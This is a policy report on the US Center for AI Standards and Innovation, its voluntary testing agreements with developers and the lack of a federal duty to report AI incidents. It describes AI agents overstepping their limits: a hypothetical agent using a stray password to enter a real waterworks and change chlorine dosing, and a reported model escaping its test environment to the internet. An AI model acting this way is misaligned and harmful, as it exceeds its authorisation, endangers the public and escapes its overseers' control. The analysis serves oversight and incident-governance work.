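# CAISI's voluntary testing agreements and the missing federal duty to report AI incidents

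## What a national receiver of AI incident reports has to do

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the United States government's centre for testing frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, and since autumn 2026 its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Developers choose whether to let CAISI test their models, and no federal law requires them to tell CAISI if a model later does something dangerous. CNA, in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026), found no general requirement for companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour when they discover it, although older laws on data breaches and on informing investors cover some cases. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S.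 Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), wrote that the government has largely trusted the industry to police itself.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or acts or is used in a way that creates a serious risk of harm. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. The receiver is the body that takes companies' reports of these events, sorts them, follows them up and passes them on. CAISI is an obvious candidate for that job because its staff already know the models, though the kind of agency it sits in makes it an odd choice.

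### What kind of agency NIST is

NIST is a non-regulatory agency, so it cannot bind companies with rules, license their products, inspect their premises or fine them. It produces measurements, standards and guidance, which companies adopt because they find them useful or because a contract or another agency's rule requires it. Its guide to handling computer security incidents, Special Publication 800-61, is typical. The intended readers, as Nelson explained in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026), are the incident-response teams of every organisation, and those teams, not NIST, respond to the incidents.

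A regulator has powers that NIST lacks. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for instance, sets binding safety standards for cars and takes in reports of defects. An operational agency deals with events as they unfold. The nearest example here is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which runs a web portal that accepts both voluntary and mandatory reports of cyber incidents, as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues noted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The agency also rehearses its response to incidents. In *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, CISA described trying out a draft playbook for AI security incidents with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure.

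The White House's AI Action Plan kept to this division of labour. As quoted in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), it told NIST, including CAISI, to work with industry so that the standards, frameworks and practices of incident-response teams take account of AI. This instruction does not make NIST the recipient of incident reports.

### Testing, sharing, reporting and responding

Much of the debate uses the word "reporting" for several different activities. In his abstract for a NIST workshop in May 2026, Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, warned that this confusion risks producing mechanisms poorly suited to their function (NIST, 2026). His slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (NIST, 2026), separate three activities. Testing before release is a fourth, and the closest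 to CAISI's own work, which NIST (2026) summed up in workshop slides in January 2026 as facilitating "testing and collaborative research".

| Activity | Purpose | When | Who tells whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Finding dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Before the public gets the model | The developer gives testers access, and they return findings |
| Information-sharing | Collective learning and prevention | Continuously | Developers, researchers, governments and civil society tell one another |
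| Incident reporting | Awareness and oversight | After an event, within a set period | The developer notifies an authority |
| Incident response | Containment and repair | In real time, once someone has identified the event | The developer's own teams and the people affected tell one another |

A hypothetical case helps distinguish the receiver's tasks. A developer called Northgate trains an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, to run the pumps of a simulated waterworks. The contractor that sold Northgate the simulation left in it a working password for a real plant in a small town. One night, the agent logs in to the real plant and lowers the chlorine dose. Eleven minutes later, the operator on duty notices and restores the dose, and nobody falls ill.

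Reporting is distinct from testing, information-sharing and response. A CAISI test a month earlier might have shown that the model picks up stray passwords. Northgate would be sharing information if it warned its rivals about this behavior. The operator's correction is response. Reporting is only the formal notice that Northgate sends to an authority afterwards.

Meserole's slides also list pitfalls, two of which matter for any receiver. Designers of a sharing scheme should avoid accidentally triggering reporting duties, since companies would then stop sharing, and lawmakers should not assume that a reporting mandate gives anyone the capacity to respond. Both warnings seem right, but his view that reports go only from industry to authority is harder to accept, because it leaves all the learning to separate, voluntary exchanges. The receiver may be the only party that sees reports from companies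 that do not talk to each other.

### The eight functions

Researchers have drawn up several lists of what a reporting system needs, and no two are the same. Bommasani and colleagues asked its designers to settle four things: which events count, what information goes into a report, who reports, and who receives the information. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) has five criteria, which treat the existence of an official channel and the existence of a legal duty as separate matters. GovAI, in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), made seven recommendations, most of them about what happens around and after the report. Taken together, the lists yield eight functions:

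1. A duty to report, because otherwise each company decides which of its failures the government hears about.
2. A definition with a threshold, so that company and receiver agree on what falls under the duty.
3. A known channel with a deadline, so that the news reaches a named desk while it is still of use.
4. Legal protection for the contents of a report, because the most useful report is often the most incriminating.
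5. Staff who triage, which means sorting reports by urgency and deciding who must act on each.
6. Power to ask for more, because first reports are thin.
7. A route to agencies able to act, because a receiver may have no authority over the thing in danger.
8. Lessons returned to developers, because other companies may be about to make the same mistake.

### One report, followed through

**The duty to report.** Northgate's managers learn on Friday what happened on Tuesday. Because they have no duty to report it, they can fix the simulation, apologise to the town and do nothing more. A more candid company would report, and would look more dangerous than Northgate as a result. With real agents in 2026, developers often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered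 cyberattacks* (2026). In 2024, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had urged the UK government to make sure that it learned of novel AI harms through a reporting process rather than from the news.

A legal duty to report may still achieve little. Bommasani and colleagues pointed to evidence of low compliance even with mandatory reporting of adverse vaccine reactions. Penalties are also rare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identifies only three provisions on serious AI incidents that state both a reporting period and a consequence for failing to report.

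A national receiver has to define what counts as an incident, and under some existing definitions Northgate would have nothing to report. At the May workshop, Raunak and Cihon proposed two categories, attacks on AI systems and "AI-induced incidents". Their working definition of the latter requires that the AI "caused harm", and nobody in the town was harmed. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), by Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act covers disruption of critical infrastructure if it is serious and irreversible, and California's law covers loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury. Eleven minutes of weak chlorine probably meets neither test. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) would count the event, because it includes events that "could have caused harm".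 The voluntary federal guidance of October 2026 probably would too, since it has a category for agents that break their operator's limits without being instructed to, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026).

Proposals differ on how broad mandatory reporting should be. GovAI wants it to cover near-misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, which is where Northgate's incident happened. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, argued for including near-misses because a series of them can reveal a recurring weakness that a single accident would not. Bommasani and colleagues recommended starting with a tightly defined set of harms, because overly broad criteria elsewhere have buried useful reports among unimportant ones. The two positions overlap. A rule such as "report any unauthorised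 entry by an agent into an outside system" is narrow, but it covers the Northgate incident without requiring that anyone fall ill first.

**The channel and the deadline.** Suppose Northgate wants to report its incident on a Friday afternoon. If no agency has published an address for reports, an engineer has to spend the afternoon calling agencies in Washington, and the password still works all weekend. EU data-protection law shows the standard remedy, which is a named authority and a 72-hour deadline. For AI incidents, the EU's deadlines are two days for a grave infrastructure disruption, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests a similar scale, from 24 hours for the worst incidents to 15 days for the mildest.

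In slides, Meserole cautioned against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. Staged reports largely address that concern. Under the European Commission's template, as Sidhu and colleagues described it, the first report covers only what went wrong and the likely cause, and definitive root causes can wait for the final report. Deciding when the deadline should start running is harder. Hoefer cited a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. The company detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Most of that delay came before detection, so a deadline that runs from detection would not have shortened it.

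People outside the company should also be able to report through the channel. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. In Northgate's case, the plant operator knew three days before the developer did.

**Legal protection.** Northgate's engineers have found in the logs that the agent tried the password twice in earlier runs, and that a supervisor saw the attempts and let them pass. This is the most instructive fact about the incident, but it is also what a plaintiff or prosecutor would most like to read, as Hoefer observed of candid reports in general. If anything in the report can be used directly in a lawsuit, Northgate's lawyers will cut this fact, and the receiver will learn about the stray password but not that a supervisor ignored the earlier attempts to use it.

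Aviation has worked on this problem for decades. International rules require near-misses to be investigated without assigning blame, as *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) recounts. In the United States, NASA collects confidential safety reports for the aviation regulator. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) draws on an EU regulation that makes reporting compulsory but non-punitive and requires identities to be removed. The regulation is good evidence that a duty to report and legal protection can coexist. Protection need not amount to amnesty, because a statute could keep the report itself out of court and still let the town sue over the chlorine using evidence from elsewhere. For AI, GovAI recommended piloting such safe harbours before settling on one.

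**Triage.** The report arrives as "brief unauthorised access to an external industrial system, resolved", in the same week as forty others, most of them about chatbots giving bad advice. Someone on the staff has to recognise that "industrial system" means a drinking water system and that "resolved" gives no information about the password. If nobody can, the report waits its turn in the queue.

A national receiver needs money to review incident reports. Bommasani and colleagues cited an estimate that it would cost billions of dollars over ten years for CISA to administer and review mandatory cyber reports. Handling reports from the few frontier AI developers would cost far less, but CAISI's whole allocation is $10 million a year. New staff would also lack a ready-made severity scale, since Sidhu and colleagues found no standard classification across the field.

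**Power to ask for more.** The triage officer asks Northgate for the agent's full activity log and learns that the contractor's files held passwords for nine other plants, and that the agent had read them all. Northgate didn't know this because nobody there had looked. If a receiver can only request the log, the company may send it, or may send just a summary or a letter from its lawyers. The log may also no longer exist, which is why GovAI wants rules on what data developers must preserve. It also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases. GovAI noted that limited, voluntary investigations of real incidents in 2026 yielded concrete lessons but left important questions open.

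The receiver has to pass reports to agencies that can act on them. Ten plants now need new passwords, and the receiver runs none of them. The Environmental Protection Agency oversees drinking water, and CISA can warn the operators. Bommasani and colleagues make sharing with agencies that have authority over the matter their first principle, partly because existing powers may deal with the harm without any new AI law. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* treats formal referral arrangements as a separate criterion. These arrangements have to exist before a report arrives. An official who must first find out whether she may lawfully forward a confidential report will lose days, while nine plants known to the receiver remain exposed.

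**Lessons returned.** By the following week the plants are safe and Northgate has cleaned its simulation, but two other developers have bought the same simulation. Unless the receiver warns them, the next agent will find the same passwords in June. Sidhu and colleagues stressed that collecting incident information does not alone produce learning or reduce risk; somebody has to analyse the reports and send back the results. GovAI proposes that developers draw up plans to fix their failures, that someone check the plans were carried out, and that the lessons be shared with the rest of the industry. Bommasani and colleagues suggested letting agencies pass on anonymised findings. In this case, one page would be enough to name the contractor, say where the file is and advise deleting it, without mentioning Northgate.

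## From AI Safety Institute to CAISI: mandate, money and staff

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up inside NIST in November 2023. The institute was to do part of the technical work under an executive order on AI that President Biden had signed a few days earlier. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* summarized its early aims as assessing the risks of AI, publishing safety benchmarks and running a consortium on responsible development. Commerce's announcement also promised standards for authenticating AI-generated content. The Associated Press reported that leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the institute.

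President Trump revoked Biden's order in his first week back in office, in January 2025. The institute remained, but its future was uncertain. It did not take part in the AI summit in Paris that February, and by late May the administration was planning to rename it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to Axios's *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). One of Axios's sources had seen an early draft of the press release, in which the institute kept largely the same responsibilities, including its international work.

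The version that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 went further by dropping the word "safety" from the institute's name, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick presented the change as a release from regulation. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). It is unclear which standards he meant, since the institute had no power to limit anyone.

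### What the June 2025 statement changed

Most of the six tasks listed in the statement overlap with the institute's work in 2023 and 2024, but several are narrower in scope or have a different purpose.

| Area of work | AI Safety Institute, 2023–24 | CAISI, from June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating models | Assessing the risks of AI in general | Unclassified tests for national-security risks, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical ones | Kept, but narrower |
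| Agreements with developers | Voluntary | Voluntary | Kept |
| Guidance and standards | Safety benchmarks, advice on reducing risks, standards for transparency, robustness and reliability | Guidelines on security, help for industry with voluntary standards | Security kept, the rest absent |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | No stated task | Dropped |
| Other federal agencies | A joint taskforce on testing for national-security risks | Joint methods and evaluations with Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and the intelligence community | Kept |
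| Foreign models | No stated task | Assessing adversaries' systems, their adoption and any hidden backdoors | Added |
| Work abroad | Cooperation on AI safety | Resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation, securing US dominance of standards | New purpose |
| Incident reports | No stated task | No stated task | None |

Most of the narrowing comes from the phrase "demonstrable risks", which the statement illustrates with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A model that helps a novice make a nerve agent clearly falls within it. The Northgate agent's entry into the waterworks could qualify under cybersecurity, but the statement doesn't mention agents that slip their operators' control. CAISI can still study such agents, because the words "such as" introduce the three examples.

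Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published a reaction welcoming the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) said the body would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating safety and vulnerabilities. A year later Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, called the renaming more than cosmetic and part of a wider loosening of federal oversight. The task list supports MacKenzie on testing and Carvao on nearly everything else. The dispute matters less for incident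 reporting, because receiving reports was not among the institute's stated aims either, so Lutnick did not remove that task when he renamed it.

The statement also makes CAISI "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government", but only to facilitate testing and joint research on commercial AI systems, so the phrase doesn't make it a national receiver of incident reports. CAISI has to be available to companies that want a model tested or a research partner in government. Companies don't have to use it, and other agencies don't have to send their own dealings with companies through it. A week earlier, in remarks reproduced in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Lutnick had said more plainly that people want "a place to go" to ask whether someone has checked a model, and that "we're not going to regulate it". If Northgate telephoned CAISI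 on that Friday afternoon about its waterworks incident, it would reach people who understand the problem, but the statement contains no instructions for what they should do next.

### The Action Plan's tasks on incidents

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick's statement, and gave CAISI a good deal of work. Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)*, an unofficial source, counts 17 tasks. The plan's recommendations on incidents, and on the threats and flaws behind them, include the following:

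- NIST and CAISI should help incident-response teams prepare for AI.
- The government should revise CISA's playbooks for cyber incidents, so that agencies' security chiefs consult their chief AI officers and, where appropriate, CAISI.
- The Department of Homeland Security, with CAISI and the national cyber director's office, should set up a centre through which operators of critical infrastructure share information about AI threats.
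- The Defense Department, Homeland Security and the office that oversees the intelligence agencies should encourage responsible sharing of information about AI vulnerabilities.

All of these are instructions to federal agencies, and they call for guidance, consultation and voluntary sharing. The playbook revision comes closest to informing CAISI of incidents, but it covers only agencies' own systems, and CAISI would hear of an incident as an expert whom the agency may consult. The process does not include a developer whose agent misbehaves in its own laboratory. As a White House policy document, the plan could not by itself oblige private companies to report. That would take a statute or a regulation made under one.

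CAISI has since produced the kind of guidance the plan asked for. By mid-November 2026, NIST had announced the centre's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*.

### A centre without a statute

No Act of Congress sets out what CAISI is for. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) noted that its responsibilities, from managing the agreements with developers to coordinating other agencies on AI risks, "are not currently codified". The Commerce Department sets them. NIST exists by statute, but a Commerce secretary can rename or redirect the centre within it, as Lutnick did with a press release. A secretary could presumably close it the same way, although Congress appropriates money for its work and would want an account of how that money was used.

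On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an executive order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the government's vocabulary, according to Yadav's *Trump officially renames Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'*. The order covers official correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, according to the text quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. It defines the new term using the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, so the subject matter stays the same unless Congress decides otherwise. By the following day, NIST had edited *Super intelligence*, its general page on the technology, first published in 2017. CAISI took its present official name some time that autumn.

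The center's tasks hardly changed. In late November, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still listed the six tasks from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other visible edits replace NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which Lutnick's statement had named as a partner, with "NIST staff". The Hugging Face breach and the summer's other agent incidents were public by then, but NIST added no task for receiving reports of future incidents.

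In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to write CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). There is no clear sign that this bill or any other has since become law. The annual defence bill, to which Congress often attaches technology measures, had not reached debate in the Senate by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The elections that month gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that it was still unclear what form any effort on AI would take.

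Without a statute, the administration can informally change whom CAISI answers to. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November 2026 that the administration had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. Critics feared that political staff might soften findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI prominence and perhaps money. Either group could be right, but the uncertainty is a problem for a company deciding whether to volunteer an embarrassing fact, because it cannot be sure who will read what it sends to CAISI.

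### Money and staff

Transformer put CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $15 million. Congress had appropriated $10 million of that, and the other $5 million was half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances upgrades to federal agencies' technology. In November, the Associated Press reported funding of $10 million a year, which matches the appropriation without the loan. The lower figure is the better guide to what CAISI can count on, since the loan runs out after its second year.

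The same difference explains why two comparisons with Britain disagree. Transformer reported that the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI's counterpart, had almost six times CAISI's funding, while the Associated Press put CAISI's allocation at about one-eighth of the British budget. Almost six times $15 million is just under $90 million, and eight times $10 million is $80 million, so both accounts imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

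No later American figure has settled the matter. Obernolte's bill would authorise $20 million, but Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. In late November, Congress had not yet agreed on even the overall totals for fiscal year 2027, according to a news summary carried alongside Defense Daily's *Napoli Departs NNSA To Lead Louisiana Tech*.

Neither Transformer nor the Associated Press gave a headcount for CAISI. Transformer called it small and said the British institute had more than three times as many staff, while the Associated Press called it tiny and mentioned departures. Longterm Wiki lists six technical teams as of April 2026, including agent security, cyber, and chemical and biological risks. If that list is right, CAISI organises its staff by the kinds of risk they test for. The best-known staff member is Paul Christiano, head of AI safety, who formerly led work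 at OpenAI on alignment, which means making language models behave as their developers intend.

### Three heads in four months

CAISI's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director, but he was out after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned on 20 July, as Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reported. Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University who had become director of NIST on 30 June, also became CAISI's acting director.

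Accounts of Burns's removal differ. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), a Commerce official said the department had decided to go another way, and sources there said Burns was still completing the formalities of joining when it chose Fall. The Washington Post, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, reported that Burns had been asked to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration at the time. Transformer also attributed the move partly to hostility towards Anthropic and wrote that the White House had stepped in. The accounts are partly compatible, since Commerce's gives the sequence of events but no motive. The Anthropic explanation is therefore the only specific one, though it rests on press reports and no official has confirmed it.

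The administration gave no reason for Fall's departure, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. But a Commerce official said everyone had understood the appointment as interim from the start, Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. Commerce expected to name a new director within weeks, but in November the Associated Press found that CAISI still had no permanent head.

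The turnover matters for incident reports because a developer's security chief may well take a delicate matter first to someone she knows, and that contact has changed twice since April. Burns's case might also deter the recruits CAISI most needs. Many people who understand frontier models well learned about them at a frontier developer, and having worked at the wrong one may now lose them the job.

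### Sidelined, but still testing

Transformer argued that the administration had sidelined CAISI, though nobody was trying to abolish it. Its main evidence was how the government decided in June 2026 to restrict access to Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, on national-security grounds. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its technical capabilities. But the decision came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence on it. Transformer added that the Commerce Department took down a web page in May about its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June.

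There is also much evidence on the other side. Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that its research and testing of frontier models had continued as before, and many observers rate its technical staff among the strongest in Washington. In his June *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd praised CAISI's "informed experts" and called for more of their research. He sent copies to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, who, according to Transformer, had more say over the Anthropic models than CAISI did. By August, OpenAI, whose models CAISI is meant to examine, had also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

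The claim in the Associated Press that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research" also needs some qualification. Besides the guidance on incident readiness, NIST was listing a joint exercise with the British institute, an agreement to support evaluation of AI that federal agencies buy, and an assessment of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4. CAISI also published an assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, which came out only in mid-June. The public probably lost access to CAISI's findings on American models, while guidance and some work on Chinese ones continued to appear. That is still a serious loss for anyone interested in incidents at American companies.

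The UK institute seems to have more influence than CAISI, although it has no direct regulatory powers either. Transformer pointed to its larger budget and its links across government. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 it took on an interim director who had been a chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency. Transformer doubted that the United States could simply copy this, because the two governments work so differently. Still, the British example suggests that a technical body without enforcement powers can have influence if the agencies that do have powers are used to hearing from it.

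In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate the reporting of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. NDTV reported that the named participants included the Commerce Department and Homeland Security but not CAISI. Taking part could have helped CAISI build reporting habits.

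## What the voluntary testing agreements give the government

CAISI gets access to American models before release under a small set of voluntary testing agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024, when the centre was still the AI Safety Institute. Each is a memorandum of understanding, which records how two parties intend to work together. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after their public release, and would work with the companies on research into measuring and reducing risks. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

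Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI had by then renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, but does not explain what changed. Microsoft announced its agreement alongside one with the UK AI Security Institute. Its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the work as testing the company's frontier models, assessing their safeguards and helping to reduce risks to national security and public safety. NIST had announced agreements with five developers by May 2026, and others may have signed since.

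*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the two companies' original memoranda as not legally binding. Their agreements are presumably still non-binding, since a spokesperson said in May 2026 that the partnerships "reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The legal form of the three newer agreements is less certain. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that they build on the earlier voluntary ones, but a company can also enter a binding contract voluntarily.

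The full texts are not public. NIST's announcements disclose these terms:

- CAISI can evaluate models before release and assess them afterwards.
- CAISI and the developers do research together.
- The two sides share information, which is meant to lead to voluntary improvements in the products.
- Testing can take place in classified environments.

NIST added that the agreements were written to be flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI. CAISI and a developer could perhaps use that flexibility to add terms covering incidents without waiting for Congress. It is unknown whether any of them have done so.

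### How an evaluation runs

An evaluation begins when the developer gives CAISI access to a model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. If a fully guarded model refuses to break into a network, the tester learns something about the refusal but not whether the model could have broken in. The model's ability matters because someone may later find a way around the refusal.

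CAISI then tests the model for dangerous abilities, mainly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. In a July 2026 cyber test, CAISI and the British institute had several models attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The full attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

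The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which remain on in the public versions, so an outsider with an ordinary subscription could not have run the same test. The results still need careful interpretation because the network had no active defenders and its designers had deliberately left a path through it. NIST's announcements of the agreements give no comparable detail about biological or chemical tests, understandably, because a good test of whether a model can help make a nerve agent would contain dangerous information.

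Experts from other agencies may join the evaluators through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which CAISI chairs. When it began in November 2024, its members came from the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA); the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, participants came from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Experts at a weapons laboratory can judge whether a model's answer about nuclear material is correct, which CAISI's own staff may be unable to do. Some of that work has to happen in classified environments because the correct answer is secret.

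TRAINS also gives CAISI regular contact with agencies that can act, which any body receiving incident reports would need. CISA and the NSA already have people in the taskforce, but they meet to test models and assess risks. The taskforce's published description includes no procedure for handling an incident at a company.

Finally, CAISI returns its findings to the developer, which decides what to do about them. In one example from September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of improvements they made because CAISI and the British institute had found security issues in their systems (NIST, 2025). So the feedback sometimes changes products, at least when the developer agrees there is a problem.

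By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that the public had not yet seen. NIST did not break the figure down by company or by type of test. The total shows that the arrangement was active, but not how thorough the tests were or how often a developer changed anything.

### A published evaluation

CAISI's most detailed public reports cover Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covers an earlier Moonshot model, and CAISI published a fuller report on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. CAISI did not need an agreement with DeepSeek because it ran the model itself on rented cloud hardware.

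The evaluators used nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. They chose the benchmarks in advance, so they could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. Two of the nine were not fully public, which lowers the chance that a model had seen the answers in training. One of these was PortBench, CAISI's own test of rewriting software in another programming language. These are some of the results from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*:

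| Benchmark | What it tests | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking exercises | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
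| Overall score | All five fields combined | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

CAISI estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a sample of the exercises. To combine the benchmarks, it borrowed a method from educational testing, in which models are like students and tasks are like exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI estimated abilities and difficulties from the results, giving each field equal weight, and converted ability to a scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek, so its odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high.

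CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier and performed much like GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model looked roughly equal to American models released only two months earlier. CAISI's evaluation usefully corrects that picture and shows why a government might want its own testers. CAISI also found the model cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks.

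These figures measure what a model can do under controlled conditions. An official could not use them to find out whether an incident had occurred, such as someone using DeepSeek V4 Pro in an attack or one of its agents getting out of a test environment.

### What a receiver would ask of the agreements

Suppose Northgate, the imaginary developer whose agent entered the control system of a real waterworks, had signed an agreement with CAISI. An official responsible for incident reports would want to know what obligations Northgate now had to the government.

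| Question | What the public terms show |
|---|---|
| Must the developer report an incident? | No duty appears in them. The unpublished texts could contain one. |
| By when? | No deadline appears. |
| Must it hand over logs and other records? | They provide for access to models and for sharing information, without mentioning records of an incident. |
| What follows if it refuses? | No penalty appears. Jackson described the 2024 memoranda as non-binding. |
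| Can it withdraw? | No rule appears. A non-binding memorandum would not prevent it. |

Outsiders cannot answer the first three questions with confidence, because "information-sharing" could cover a promise to notify CAISI after a serious incident. If OpenAI or Anthropic made such a promise in a non-binding memorandum, CAISI could not enforce it in court. The three newer agreements might be stricter, but it would be odd for NIST to announce agreements that contain a binding duty to report incidents and not mention that duty.

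A company that refused might still fear informal consequences, such as losing goodwill in Washington or having the administration use some other power against it. That fear might persuade a company to cooperate, but it would not settle which incidents the company should report or by what date.

In a post-deployment assessment, CAISI examines a model that is already on sale. CAISI may find weaknesses in the model, but it does not learn about a particular incident unless somebody reports it. Such an assessment would not have covered the Northgate incident, because Northgate's agent entered the plant during training, before deployment.

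Kimi K3 illustrates the difference between testing a model and learning what it does later. The July evaluation found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), citing a researcher's account, wrote in a letter to Lutnick that the model escaped from a test environment in August and reached the open internet. Moonshot had no announced agreement with CAISI, so the case does not show how a signatory would behave. But more testing in July would not have informed the government of an escape in August.

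### The executive order of June 2026

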